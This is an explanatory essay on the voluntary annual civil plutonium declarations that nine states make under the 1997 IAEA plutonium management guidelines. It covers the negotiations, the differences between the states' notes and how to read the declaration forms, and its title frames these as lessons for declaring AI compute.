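# Voluntary Declarations of Civil Plutonium under the 1997 Guidelines, and What They Teach about Declaring AI Compute

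## Civil plutonium and why its quantity matters

Plutonium is a radioactive metal that forms inside nuclear reactors. It can fuel reactors or form the core of a nuclear weapon. Civil plutonium is plutonium in peaceful nuclear activities, together with any military plutonium that a government no longer needs for defence and has brought under the 1997 Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium. In connection with those guidelines, nine states made a voluntary commitment to publish their civil holdings every year through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The record of these declarations is relevant to whether governments could usefully declare their AI compute, meaning the stock of specialised chips that train and run AI models.

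### How plutonium forms and why states separated it

Most of the uranium in reactor fuel is uranium-238, an isotope (a form of the element with a particular atomic weight) that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays with a half-life of 24 minutes into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. Some of the plutonium atoms split and release energy. Others absorb more neutrons and become plutonium-240, plutonium-241 or plutonium-242, so the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more mixed its plutonium becomes. In spent fuel from a typical power reactor, plutonium-239 makes up 50 to 60 per cent of the plutonium and plutonium-240 about 25 per cent, according to *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control specialists.

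Reprocessing chemically separates this plutonium, and the leftover uranium, from the rest of the spent fuel. In the standard method, PUREX, plant operators chop up the fuel, dissolve it in hot nitric acid and extract the plutonium with an organic solvent. They must work by remote control behind heavy shielding because the fuel also contains fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. Detailed descriptions of the chemistry have been publicly available since the 1950s. The product is called separated plutonium until someone irradiates it in a reactor.

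States began reprocessing power-reactor fuel on a large scale to separate plutonium for the first loads of breeder reactors, which turn uranium-238 into more plutonium than they consume. *Global Stocks of Separated Plutonium* (von Hippel and Takubo, 2020) traces the programmes to the 1960s and 1970s, when planners feared that demand for uranium would outrun supply and expected breeders to become the main source of electricity after 2000. France and the United Kingdom, which had learned to reprocess fuel in their weapons programmes, sold reprocessing services abroad. The Soviet Union took back and reprocessed the fuel it had supplied to its satellite states.

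Liquid-sodium cooling made breeders, which are fast reactors, more expensive than water-cooled reactors, and only a few prototypes ever ran. The growth of nuclear power slowed and then stopped after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, so the worry about uranium supply went away. By 2021, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Japan had all ended their fast-reactor programmes, and only Russia, China and India were still building fast reactors (Gilinsky and Sokolski, 2021, *For the NPT to work, plutonium has to go*).

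The reprocessing plants, meanwhile, kept running. France turned to mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides that ordinary reactors can burn, and offered to make it for its foreign customers too. Kuperman (2019), in *Challenges of plutonium fuel*, found that MOX fuel for ordinary reactors had cost three to nine times as much as uranium fuel, and that five of the seven countries in the study had decided to phase out their commercial MOX activities. The United Kingdom built a MOX plant for its customers' plutonium, could not get it to work properly and abandoned it. Reprocessing plants therefore separated plutonium faster than reactors consumed it. Von Hippel and Takubo calculate that the world's civil stock doubled in the two decades after 1997. In *Proliferation aspects of plutonium recycling* (2002), even the Swiss nuclear consultant Bruno Pellaud, who defended plutonium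 fuel, regarded the build-up of separated plutonium as the real problem, but his remedy was to burn more of it as MOX.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* estimates that the world held about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025, of which about 430 tonnes was not directly available for weapons. The United Kingdom accounted for 116.8 tonnes of civil plutonium, France for 99.5, Russia for 66.1 and Japan for 44.4.

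### Why separated plutonium is more sensitive than spent fuel

Spent fuel held roughly 2,000 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2013, by von Hippel and Takubo's figure, far more than anyone has separated. This plutonium causes less immediate concern because it is diluted with about a hundred times as much uranium and mixed with highly radioactive fission products. A thief could not handle a spent fuel assembly without remote equipment, whereas workers can handle separated plutonium without radiation shielding, although it is dangerous to inhale or swallow. Because of this difference, the US Department of Energy's *Technical Summary Report for Surplus Weapons-Usable Plutonium Disposition* adopted commercial spent fuel as its benchmark. The aim was to make surplus weapons plutonium as unattractive and inaccessible as the plutonium in that fuel. The protection weakens as the fission products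 decay, and von Hippel and Takubo expect spent fuel to become a concern in its own right in a century or so.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) expresses the difference as the time a state would need to turn each form of plutonium into finished metal parts for an explosive device. It estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide and fresh MOX fuel, and one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel. These estimates assume that the state already has every plant it needs and has tested its processes. A state with no reprocessing plant would need much longer for spent fuel, so for most countries the estimates understate the gap between spent fuel and the other forms. The estimates also imply that making plutonium into MOX fuel adds very little delay until the fuel has been irradiated in a reactor.

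### Whether reactor-grade plutonium works in a weapon

The size of civil plutonium stocks matters because plutonium from power reactors can be used in bombs, although weapon designers prefer plutonium with a higher share of plutonium-239. A state that makes plutonium for weapons removes the fuel after a brief irradiation, which gives about 93 per cent plutonium-239. In American usage, plutonium with less than 80 per cent is "reactor-grade".

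The official American position is that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in nuclear weapons. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) describes the difficulties of using it. The most important is that plutonium-240 fissions spontaneously and emits neutrons, which can start the chain reaction before the surrounding explosive has fully compressed the metal. The device then blows itself apart early. Plutonium-238 adds heat, and americium-241, which builds up as plutonium-241 decays, emits penetrating gamma rays that endanger the people who handle the material. But the department calculated that even if the chain reaction started at the worst possible moment, a simple first-generation device would have a yield of one or a few kilotons. A one-kiloton bomb would have about a third of the Hiroshima weapon's radius of destruction. Advanced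 weapon states could design around the problem almost entirely. The department also conceded that every state with plutonium weapons had chosen to make weapons-grade material for them.

Pellaud put more weight on that last fact. In Pellaud's classification, plutonium with 18 to 30 per cent plutonium-240 is only "conceivably usable", and plutonium recovered from spent MOX fuel is "practically unusable". Much of the case is about heat. A device with 8 kg of reactor-grade plutonium would give off about 100 watts, compared with 8 watts for one with 3 kg of weapons-grade. The physicist J. Carson Mark had calculated that the reactor-grade core, inside ten centimetres of high explosive, would settle at 190 °C. Many explosives begin to break down significantly at temperatures above 100 °C. Mark thought the problem could be solved, because a heat-conducting bridge with a cross-section of one square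 centimetre could halve the temperature rise. Pellaud replied that Mark had dismissed the practical engineering, and that fuel from modern reactors, which stays in the reactor longer, would yield even hotter plutonium. Alexander DeVolpi, writing in an American Physical Society newsletter in 2015, went further and called extensively irradiated reactor-grade plutonium "effectively demilitarized".

The two camps also disagree about one nuclear test. The United States announced in 1977, and again in 1994, that it had exploded a device made with British reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. Pellaud objected that "reactor-grade" then meant anything above 7 per cent plutonium-240, and that British reactors of the time could not have produced what the term means now. The plutonium-240 content was presumably around 12 per cent. *Plutonium isotopics*, an Australian government paper, reports similar suggestions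 but does not deny that reactor-grade plutonium could make an explosive. Gregory Jones maintains that the 1962 material was truly reactor-grade, in a book summarised by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2018).

The test matters less than the attention it gets suggests, because the argument from a minimum yield does not depend on it. Pellaud, too, accepts that a builder who had mastered implosion could in principle make a crude device from reactor-grade plutonium. The two sides still disagree about how hard that would be and who could do it. The dissenters have a fair point about terrorists and small programmes, but a weaker one about states that already build warheads. Some civil plutonium is outside this dispute. Pellaud says that gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors often produce a purer grade whose use in explosives is "demonstrated and thus undisputed". Inspectors apply the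 same rules to every grade except plutonium with more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, which is too hot for any weapon. Pellaud proposed dividing plutonium into three categories for controls.

### The significant quantity

The IAEA plans inspections using the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...". For plutonium, this is 8 kg. The figure is larger than the amount that would end up in the device because it allows for losses in processing and manufacture. It is not a critical mass, which is the least material that will sustain a chain reaction. The figure is based on a first-generation implosion bomb of the Nagasaki type. Skilled designers need less, and the United States has declassified the fact that 4 kg is sufficient.

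One tonne of plutonium is 125 significant quantities of 8 kg each, or enough for 250 devices at 4 kg each. The British stock of 116.8 tonnes is 14,600 significant quantities, so a discrepancy of 0.1 per cent would be more than 14 of them. National totals in tonnes can therefore show whether a stock is growing, but rounding can hide an amount that would matter a great deal to a weapons programme.

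### Who inspects, and who sees the figures

Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA tries to detect any diversion of nuclear material from its declared peaceful use. Their scope depends on a state's status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The treaty recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities in the state, including material the state has failed to declare. This requirement applies to Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland, the four participants in the 1997 guidelines without nuclear weapons.

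The treaty does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspection. Each has nevertheless signed a voluntary-offer agreement, partly to answer complaints that safeguards put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The state lists civil facilities or material, and the IAEA selects what it will inspect from that list. The state may also withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of the agreement. The IAEA words its annual findings accordingly. For 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, it concluded that the material it safeguarded at the selected sites in the five states had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow. That finding does not cover a reprocessing plant that the state left off its list or that the IAEA did not select.

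Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has run a separate inspection system since its treaty came into force in 1958. Its Commission must satisfy itself that users in member states do not divert nuclear material from the uses they have declared. Euratom's safeguards also cover civil plutonium in France, although France is a nuclear-weapon state.

Inspection does not make the figures public. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for comprehensive agreements and the framework for voluntary offers, forbids the agency to pass on what it learns to "any State, organization or person". The agency's Board of Governors and staff may receive specific details only as far as their safeguards duties require. Even to publish a summary of the material under safeguards, the agency needs a decision of the Board and the consent of the states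 concerned. The rule protects commercial and industrial secrets, and without it states would probably have been less willing to admit inspectors.

The five nuclear-weapon states had also agreed to notify the IAEA before exporting more than a kilogram of plutonium for peaceful purposes to a state without nuclear weapons. Those notices covered only shipments, not what each state held at home. So in the mid-1990s, as reprocessing plants added to civil stocks every year, inspectors had figures for some of the plutonium but could not release them. For much of the rest, which was in the nuclear-weapon states, they had no inspected figures at all. Some governments published totals voluntarily, but there was no common annual account. Outsiders who wanted to know how much separated plutonium a country held had to combine whatever it chose to disclose with independent estimates.

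## What the nine states promised in 1997

Governments had already tried and failed once to bring surplus civil plutonium under international control. The IAEA's statute lets the agency require states to deposit with it any plutonium beyond their current needs, to prevent stockpiling. The agency had never used this power, but the IAEA Bulletin reported that growing stocks had revived interest in it by the late 1970s. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the United States pressed other countries to curtail reprocessing. In December 1978 the agency's Director General convened an expert group to design a system of international plutonium storage.

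Under the basic plan, states would place separated plutonium that they did not currently need for reactors, fuel production or research in stores under international control, and would withdraw it under agreed rules. According to *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (Berkhout, 1997), the group had trouble settling what counted as excess, when plutonium could leave the stores, and where the stores should be. While the group was still working, a minister told Parliament that Britain did not envisage storing any plutonium except what came from reprocessing on its own soil (Hansard, *plutonium storage*).

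The hardest question was who would decide whether to release stored plutonium. In the strictest version, a state that wanted its plutonium back would have to submit a statement of use, and the IAEA could keep the material if it doubted that the use was peaceful. In the loosest, states would register their excess plutonium voluntarily and get it back on request. The experts spent three years on a single plan. In early 1982, a group of developing countries proposed a less restrictive one, and three other countries responded with a plan stricter than the original (de Montmollin 1983, *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*). The experts sent all three plans to the IAEA's Board of Governors without recommending any of them, and by the mid-1980s the idea was dormant.

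### The talks among the nine

The fullest contemporary account of the next attempt is by its chairman, P.H. Agrell of the British Department of Trade and Industry. He described the nearly finished guidelines at a Vienna symposium in June 1997, and his paper appears in the IAEA's *Nuclear fuel cycle and reactor strategies* (1997). Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General, convened informal discussions in 1992 and 1993 with the states most directly concerned, but these reached no clear conclusions. The participants decided to continue outside the agency, though in informal contact with its staff, and from 1994 they worked on their own guidelines. After minor changes of membership, the group consisted of the five nuclear-weapon states and Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland. Berkhout, writing a week before most of the governments sent their notes, said the nine had been negotiating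 since 1992, which treats the two phases as one.

Two developments had brought plutonium back onto the agenda. Civil stocks were still growing. Blix told the same symposium that reprocessing plants had separated 22 tonnes in 1996, while reactors had used only 8. Disarmament was also about to release at least 50 tonnes from each of the American and Russian weapons programmes. Berkhout names Japan as the chief sponsor of the talks. The Japanese government feared that other countries would grow suspicious of its civil programme as its stock grew, and hoped that more openness would reassure them.

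The United States proposed a broader agreement in which states would also report their highly enriched uranium, the other main material for nuclear weapons, and adopt a specific timetable for reducing civil plutonium. Russia and European states opposed the uranium proposal, arguing that highly enriched uranium, unlike plutonium, was a valuable commodity in international trade and that information about stocks was proprietary or confidential. At the time, Russia was selling highly enriched uranium to Germany and others for research reactors, and European enrichment companies wanted deals over uranium from Russian weapons. The other parties also rejected the timetable because they expected to hold large and growing plutonium stocks for years.

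Agrell recalled that surplus military plutonium and the extent of safeguards caused the group the most difficulty. Material takes years to move from military to peaceful use, and the group wanted to avoid an "ill-defined grey zone" in between that a state seeking weapons could exploit. It therefore decided to apply the guidelines as soon as a government designated plutonium as no longer required for defence. The members decided not to pre-empt negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. They also chose to publish only national totals, without a breakdown by owner or location, because more detail could expose commercial or security secrets. As late as June 1997, there was "some hesitation" about publishing figures for plutonium in spent fuel.

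The group did not try to create a new institution or a binding agreement. Agrell cited the extra negotiation this would require and the failure of the storage talks, but put more weight on the argument that the future of nuclear power depended on public acceptance, so public understanding deserved priority over new intergovernmental machinery. This explains why the guidelines are much stronger on publication than on control. The storage talks had broken down over whether anyone could withhold a state's plutonium from it, and the nine states left that question out of the guidelines.

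### What the guidelines contain

The guidelines have fifteen paragraphs and three annexes. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998) contains their full text and all nine covering notes. The guidelines begin by affirming every state's right to peaceful nuclear energy and its "sovereign responsibility" for the nuclear material under its jurisdiction.

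Under paragraphs 2 to 4, the guidelines cover separated plutonium, plutonium in unirradiated MOX fuel and other unirradiated products, and plutonium in the course of manufacture. They apply to all such material in peaceful activities and to military plutonium that a government has designated as surplus. They exclude plutonium with more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, plutonium used in gram quantities or as a sensing component in instruments, and material that the IAEA has exempted or released from safeguards. Each government therefore decides for itself which of its plutonium counts as civil and which as military. The guidelines do not require it to designate any plutonium as surplus or to disclose how much it has kept for weapons.

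Much of the next part of the guidelines restates duties the nine had already accepted on non-proliferation, safety and physical protection. An annex sets security levels by quantity. For 2 kilograms or more, for example, a state must admit only people it has established are trustworthy, and post guards in close contact with response forces. Paragraph 8 allows storage of more than 15 grams of separated plutonium only at reprocessing plants, fabrication plants and other sites the government has authorised. Under the same paragraph, governments should bear in mind the security benefit of having few such sites.

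Paragraph 9, on accounting, requires each state to divide its facilities into material balance areas, zones where the operator can measure all the plutonium that enters and leaves. The operator uses these measurements to keep a book inventory, the amount that ought to be present, and periodically checks it against a physical inventory, the amount actually there. The state must also estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, investigate any difference between what a shipper and a receiver measured, evaluate unmeasured losses as they accumulate, and provide for regular verification of the records. These requirements are demanding, but the guidelines do not require a state to publish its accounts, the measurement uncertainty or any corrections along with its national total.

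Paragraphs 10 to 12 concern transfers. A state must obtain formal assurances from the government of a country without nuclear weapons before allowing more than 50 grams of plutonium to go there in any twelve months. That government must promise that the plutonium will be used only for peaceful purposes, kept under IAEA safeguards and effective physical protection, and not passed on without the supplier's consent. For shipments of separated plutonium above the same threshold, whatever the destination, the recipient must also provide a certificate stating the quantity, the approximate delivery date, the final destination, the end use and the timetable for using it. The recipient's government must confirm the certificate is correct.

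The two governments must then discuss the shipment in light of several factors, including what the recipient has published about its plutonium holdings and its strategy for using them. This is the only place in the guidelines where another government can make practical use of a declaration. A supplier could point to a large unused stock when asking why the recipient needed more. But the guidelines do not require the supplier to refuse. Members of the European Community apply the transfer rules among themselves in light of their Euratom Treaty obligations.

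Paragraph 13 is about the size of stocks. Each government commits itself to managing plutonium in ways that are consistent with its national decisions on the fuel cycle and that ensure peaceful use or safe, permanent disposal. In forming its strategy it will take into account:

- the need to avoid adding to the risk of proliferation, especially while plutonium is in storage;
- the safety of workers, the public and the environment;
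- the plutonium's value as a resource, weighed with costs, benefits and the state of the budget;
- the importance of balancing supply and demand, including demand for reasonable working stocks, "as soon as practical".

The last item is the closest the guidelines come to the timetable the United States had wanted. The commitment is weak, because a government promises only to consider the importance of balance when it makes its plans. The paragraph sets no date or ceiling and does not define a reasonable working stock. A state that expected to burn its plutonium in reactors decades later could say it was complying, and the reference to resource value gave it another argument for waiting. World civil stocks kept growing after 1997.

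Paragraph 14 covers publication, with the stated aim of increasing "the transparency and public understanding" of plutonium management. It has three parts, and not every state accepted all of them. Under 14(i), a government publishes occasional brief statements of its strategy for nuclear power and the fuel cycle, with its general plans for its plutonium. Under 14(ii), it publishes an annual statement of its holdings of unirradiated plutonium, on a standard form. Under 14(iii), it publishes an annual estimate of the plutonium in its spent civil reactor fuel, on another form.

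The forms record each state's position at 31 December but set no submission deadline. Some governments reported quickly. Britain had already published its own figures for eleven years. It moved its reporting date from 31 March to 31 December to match the others, and released its first figures in the new format on 2 December 1997, according to Hansard (1997). It sent the IAEA its first strategy statement the following month. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, eight of the nine states had provided figures for the end of 1996 by the time the guidelines appeared in the spring of 1998. Russia followed in September 1998 with figures for 1 July 1996, which were more than two years old.

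In paragraph 15, governments say they are willing to share experience, cooperate on practical problems and join a review at an agreed time "not less than five years" after notifying the IAEA. The review could therefore take place no earlier than December 2002, but the paragraph sets no deadline for it. The nine continued to consult each other after 1997. The programme for the Institute for Science and International Security's March 2000 conference, *Civil Separated Plutonium Stocks*, lists Andreas Friedrich of the Swiss foreign ministry as chairman of their informal group.

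### Nine notes instead of a treaty

Each state sent the Director General a note verbale, a formal unsigned diplomatic note, with the guidelines attached. No state signed the guidelines themselves. France dated its note 28 November 1997 and the other eight dated theirs 1 December. The shared text has a blank for the government's name, so each commitment reads as that government's own policy. In the notes, the governments "present information" on policies they have decided to adopt rather than exchange promises with one another, and they state most of what they add as intentions.

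Agrell compared this with the guidelines of the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers' Group, two groups of states that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. According to the United Nations (2000), the Zangger Committee decided at the outset that its status was informal and that its decisions would not legally bind its members. The nine states made the same kind of political commitment for a different purpose. Export guidelines set out what a government's own officials should approve, whereas the 1997 guidelines also committed governments to supply information to the outside world every year.

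Each government asked the IAEA to circulate the note, the guidelines and any later statements to all member states. None asked it to check the published figures, remind governments that were late or comment on gaps. The guidelines create no secretariat and set no penalty for missing a declaration. They also contain no procedure for leaving, so a government can stop without giving notice or reasons, and other states cannot easily tell whether a missing declaration is late or the government has withdrawn. This became a problem when China stopped reporting after its figure for the end of 2016.

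A binding alternative was conceivable at the time. In September 1997 a diplomatic conference had agreed the text of a convention on the safety of spent fuel and radioactive waste, with compulsory national reports and peer review. But that convention mainly concerned safety, while the plutonium group had to accommodate five nuclear-weapon states that wanted different treatment for their military surpluses. Each could write its own terms in its separate note.

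### How the notes differ

Most of the wording is identical in all nine notes. The main differences concern what each government would publish, what it would place under safeguards, and whether it wanted similar guidelines for highly enriched uranium.

| State | Annual figures promised | Publication of surplus military plutonium | Additional safeguards intended | Favours similar uranium guidelines |
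|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Germany, Japan, Switzerland | Unirradiated plutonium and spent fuel | Not applicable | None beyond existing agreements | Yes |
| France, United Kingdom | Unirradiated plutonium and spent fuel | From designation as surplus | All civil plutonium, by the IAEA or Euratom | Yes |
| United States | Unirradiated plutonium and spent fuel | From designation as surplus | All civil plutonium, by the IAEA | Yes |
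| Russia | Unirradiated plutonium and spent fuel | Only after transfer to peaceful use | Only plutonium transferred from military use | No |
| China | Unirradiated plutonium only | Only after transfer to peaceful use | Only plutonium transferred from military use | No |

China made the narrowest commitment. The other eight governments said they intended to publish regular information on how they managed their plutonium, while China said it would publish the information "specified in paragraphs 14(i) and (ii)". It therefore promised strategy statements and annual figures for unirradiated plutonium, but not figures for plutonium in spent fuel. This limit applies even though the guidelines attached to China's note include paragraph 14(iii), like the other states', and the note describes them as policies China has decided to apply. A footnote directs readers to interpret the guidelines together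 with the covering note, and China would have had no reason to cite two of the three sub-paragraphs there if it had meant to accept the third. Agrell did not name the states that were hesitant about spent fuel, but China's note is the only one that leaves it out.

Spent fuel contains the plutonium that a country could separate next. When a state declares both its separated plutonium and the plutonium in its spent fuel, readers can see roughly how much it could add to its separated stock by reprocessing, and can compare changes in one with changes in the other. Because China omits the spent-fuel figure, readers would have to estimate it from the operation of China's reactors.

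Russia and China also said that they would apply 14(i) and 14(ii) to surplus military plutonium only after transferring it to peaceful uses, whereas the common text covers it from the moment it is designated surplus. This restored, for publication at least, much of the grey zone that the group had tried to remove. Russia could announce that it no longer needed some of its weapons plutonium and, without departing from its note, leave that plutonium out of its declarations for years. By 2010 the United States was the only nuclear-weapon state that had declared any surplus military plutonium under the scheme, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)* (2004, revised 2010).

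The five nuclear-weapon states also differed on safeguards. In June 1997 they were still considering whether to offer all their civil plutonium for safeguards, or only plutonium transferred from military programmes. By December, France, Britain and the United States had said they intended to offer all of it as soon as practicable, although France and Britain left open whether the IAEA or Euratom would inspect it. Russia and China limited their offers to plutonium transferred from military activities, so in their notes they offered no additional safeguards on plutonium that had been civil from the start, such as the product of a commercial reprocessing plant. Russia and the United States each said it intended to work with the other and the IAEA to verify plutonium no longer needed for defence.

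All nine governments hoped that other states with civil plutonium would adopt similar policies. Another state could have joined without anyone's permission by sending its own note, but this ease gave it no reason to join. The institute's 2010 survey still listed India, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden as states whose missing declarations left the record incomplete.

### The 2009 change and highly enriched uranium

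The IAEA's online index of the scheme's documents, also titled *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies*, lists one modification to the guidelines, which the agency published on 17 August 2009. This change revised only paragraph 7, to reflect developments in the physical protection of nuclear material, and left the scope, forms, publication commitments and balancing aim unchanged.

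Even this limited change took more than two and a half years, because each government again had to send its own note. Germany sent the first on 23 January 2007. China, France, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom followed on 1 February and the United States on 7 February, but Belgium did not send its note until 22 October 2008. The IAEA published the change only after it had heard from all nine. A disputed change to what states reported would have been much harder to make, since one slow government could delay even an uncontroversial update for so long.

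Highly enriched uranium was the obvious candidate for a wider scheme. It is uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The guidelines do not cover it, although they acknowledge that it is sensitive and that governments should manage it as responsibly as plutonium. In their notes, all the governments except China's and Russia's said that similar guidelines should apply to highly enriched uranium, and that they intended to consult like-minded governments about "the possibility of establishing such guidelines". European states had opposed including uranium in the plutonium scheme, so this wording looks like a compromise that left the American idea open without committing anyone to a figure. No common guidelines on uranium followed.

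By August 2005 Britain, France and Germany had gone ahead on their own and were regularly disclosing their civil highly enriched uranium in their plutonium declarations, according to an earlier revision of the Institute for Science and International Security's survey. Five years later they were still the only three states doing so. The United States, which had proposed uranium reporting, had not joined them, nor had Belgium, Japan or Switzerland, which had also endorsed the idea in their notes. The British, French and German disclosures weaken the argument that national uranium totals were too commercially sensitive to publish, at least for countries like theirs, but they do not show that Russia, with its large uranium trade, could have published its totals with no more commercial harm.

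In 2010 the institute urged the nine to meet, review the guidelines, invite more countries, and consider adding civil highly enriched uranium and total military plutonium stocks. Paragraph 15 allowed them to hold such a review at any time from December 2002 if they agreed on the date. Britain, France and Germany chose to report their civil highly enriched uranium, but none had promised to do so in 1997, and any of them could stop without departing from its note.

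## How a declaration is filled in and read

Every year a participating government fills in two standard forms from the guidelines, Annex B for separated plutonium and Annex C for plutonium in spent fuel, and sends them to the IAEA with a short note verbale. China committed to filling in only Annex B. The agency adds a cover page and publishes the set as a numbered addendum to INFCIRC/549.

The IAEA can take days or months to publish a declaration. According to its online index, Japan's note for the end of 2024 was dated 8 August 2025, and the agency issued it on 13 August. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), which summarises the declarations each year, noted in *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025) that Britain had sent its figures in September 2024 but that the agency did not put them online until the following June. Britain's nuclear regulator had meanwhile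 released the same figures. A missing circular on the IAEA's website therefore does not necessarily mean that a government has sent nothing.

### The form for separated plutonium

The blank Annex B, which the IAEA published with the guidelines, has four lines for the plutonium in a country on 31 December. Beside each figure, the government repeats the previous year's in brackets. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, gave these amounts in *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom*:

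- Line 1, separated plutonium in product stores at reprocessing plants: 137.5 tonnes.
- Line 2, plutonium in the course of manufacture or in unfinished products, at fabrication plants or elsewhere: 0.4 tonnes.
- Line 3, plutonium in unirradiated MOX fuel or other finished products, at reactor sites or elsewhere: 2.0 tonnes.
- Line 4, separated plutonium anywhere else: 1.0 tonne.

The four lines add up to 140.9 tonnes. The standard form has no row for this total, but Britain and France add one.

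Lines 1 to 3 follow plutonium from the reprocessing plant through the fuel factory to the reactor, so the distribution gives some idea of what a country is doing with its stock. Almost 98 per cent of the plutonium in Britain is in product stores. The pattern is different in France, which makes and burns MOX fuel. The IAEA's *Communication Received from France Concerning Its Policies* (2024) lists 63.2 tonnes in product stores, 7.8 tonnes in manufacture, 39.1 tonnes in finished products and 0.6 tonnes elsewhere at the end of 2023. These proportions are a starting point for judging whether a country holds more than the "reasonable working stocks" mentioned in the guidelines. They do not settle the matter, because a government does not have to distinguish plutonium its reactors will need next year from plutonium for which it has no plans.

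Countries use line 4 for very different material. France explains in a footnote that it uses the line for plutonium still in process at reprocessing plants and for separated plutonium at research facilities. The United States entered 44.8 of its 49.4 tonnes there at the end of 2024, and IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* describes most of that as probably still in weapon components. Annex B has no entry for isotopic composition, so a tonne of surplus American weapons plutonium counts the same as a tonne from French power-reactor fuel.

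Three notes follow the four lines. In note (i), the government states how much of the plutonium on those lines belongs to foreign bodies. In note (ii), it states how much plutonium is in other countries and therefore not included in the four lines. In note (iii), it states how much of the plutonium on the four lines is in international shipment and has not yet reached the recipient state. The wording implies that the sender keeps a shipment on its own form until the shipment arrives. If both governments follow this rule, plutonium in transit on 31 December is counted exactly once.

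Governments do not all fill in the form the same way. In the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Russian Federation Concerning its Policies* (2024), Russia reported 64.9 tonnes for the end of 2023, using figures from Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. It left notes (i) and (ii) blank, omitted the shipment note and the previous year's figures, and added that it was giving no storage locations for lines 2 to 4. The blanks probably mean zero, but Russia could have stated that explicitly, as Britain does for its plutonium abroad.

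The previous year's figures in a declaration can partly replace a missing one. The United States sent no declaration for the end of 2023, so IPFM temporarily used the 2022 figures in its world total. The next American declaration included some data for 2023, including a total of about 49 tonnes. Governments also use later declarations to correct earlier ones. Belgium, for example, revised its separated plutonium figures for the end of 2011 in a note sent in November 2014, according to the IAEA's index.

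### Spent fuel and the plutonium on neither form

Annex C has three lines for plutonium in spent fuel, covering fuel at civil reactor sites, at reprocessing plants and elsewhere. The figures are estimates because operators can measure the plutonium directly only after dissolving the fuel, so until then they calculate how much has formed. For the end of 2024, Britain reported 10 tonnes at reactor sites, 21 tonnes at reprocessing plants and less than 500 kg elsewhere.

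The location of spent fuel suggests how soon a country could separate more plutonium. At the end of 2023, France had 306.1 tonnes of plutonium in spent fuel, of which 188.8 tonnes were at its reprocessing plants. Russia had 204 tonnes, with only 8 tonnes at reprocessing plants. In the IAEA's *Communication Received from the United States of America Concerning its Policies* (2023), the United States estimated that it had 804 tonnes at the end of 2022, with none at a reprocessing plant.

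A note on the guidelines' blank Annex C postpones the question of how declarations should treat spent fuel sent for direct disposal, meaning burial without reprocessing, until governments have concrete plans for it. Britain's form for 2024 still included the note.

Plutonium in an operating reactor appears on neither form. A MOX assembly leaves Annex B once the reactor has irradiated it, but its plutonium enters Annex C only when the operator removes the fuel. The United States estimated that its civil reactor cores held 64 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2022, more than its whole declared stock of separated plutonium. Russia specifies that it includes MOX fuel loaded into a core but not yet used. The guidelines do not specify how much irradiation moves fuel out of Annex B, so governments could stop counting it there at slightly different times.

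Waste leaves the declarations too, once the IAEA has terminated safeguards on it. The American notes for 2022 show how large this effect can be. The United States had declared 61.5 tonnes of government plutonium excess to its national security needs and had accepted another 0.4 tonnes from other countries, making 61.9 tonnes. It accounted for this amount as follows:

- 49.2 tonnes was still separated plutonium, on lines 3 and 4 of Annex B.
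- 7.8 tonnes was in spent fuel, on Annex C.
- 4.7 tonnes had gone to waste after safeguards ended.
- 0.2 tonnes had decayed since September 1994.

The amount in waste had reached 5.3 tonnes by the end of 2024. The standard forms do not require this reconciliation. Without it, a reader who saw a surplus stock fall could not tell whether the government had irradiated the plutonium, buried it or returned it to military use.

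The other technical exclusions, such as plutonium with more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, have little effect on the totals, but the exclusion of military plutonium has a much larger one. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that about 140 tonnes was in weapons or available for them at the beginning of 2025. The forms also omit some plutonium that states have promised not to use in weapons. Russia made that promise for 15 tonnes under a 1997 agreement on production reactors and for another 25 tonnes under a 2010 agreement with the United States, from which it formally withdrew in October 2025. The panel counts these 40 tonnes, whose status Russia's 1997 note left unclear, separately from Russia's declared civil stock.

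### From plutonium in the country to plutonium owned

The four lines of Annex B show where plutonium is, but not whose it is. A reader can work out the stock that belongs to a country with the help of notes (i) and (ii):

**Owned = (line 1 + line 2 + line 3 + line 4) − foreign-owned plutonium in the country + the country's own plutonium abroad**

The shipment note does not enter the calculation, because the four lines already include that material.

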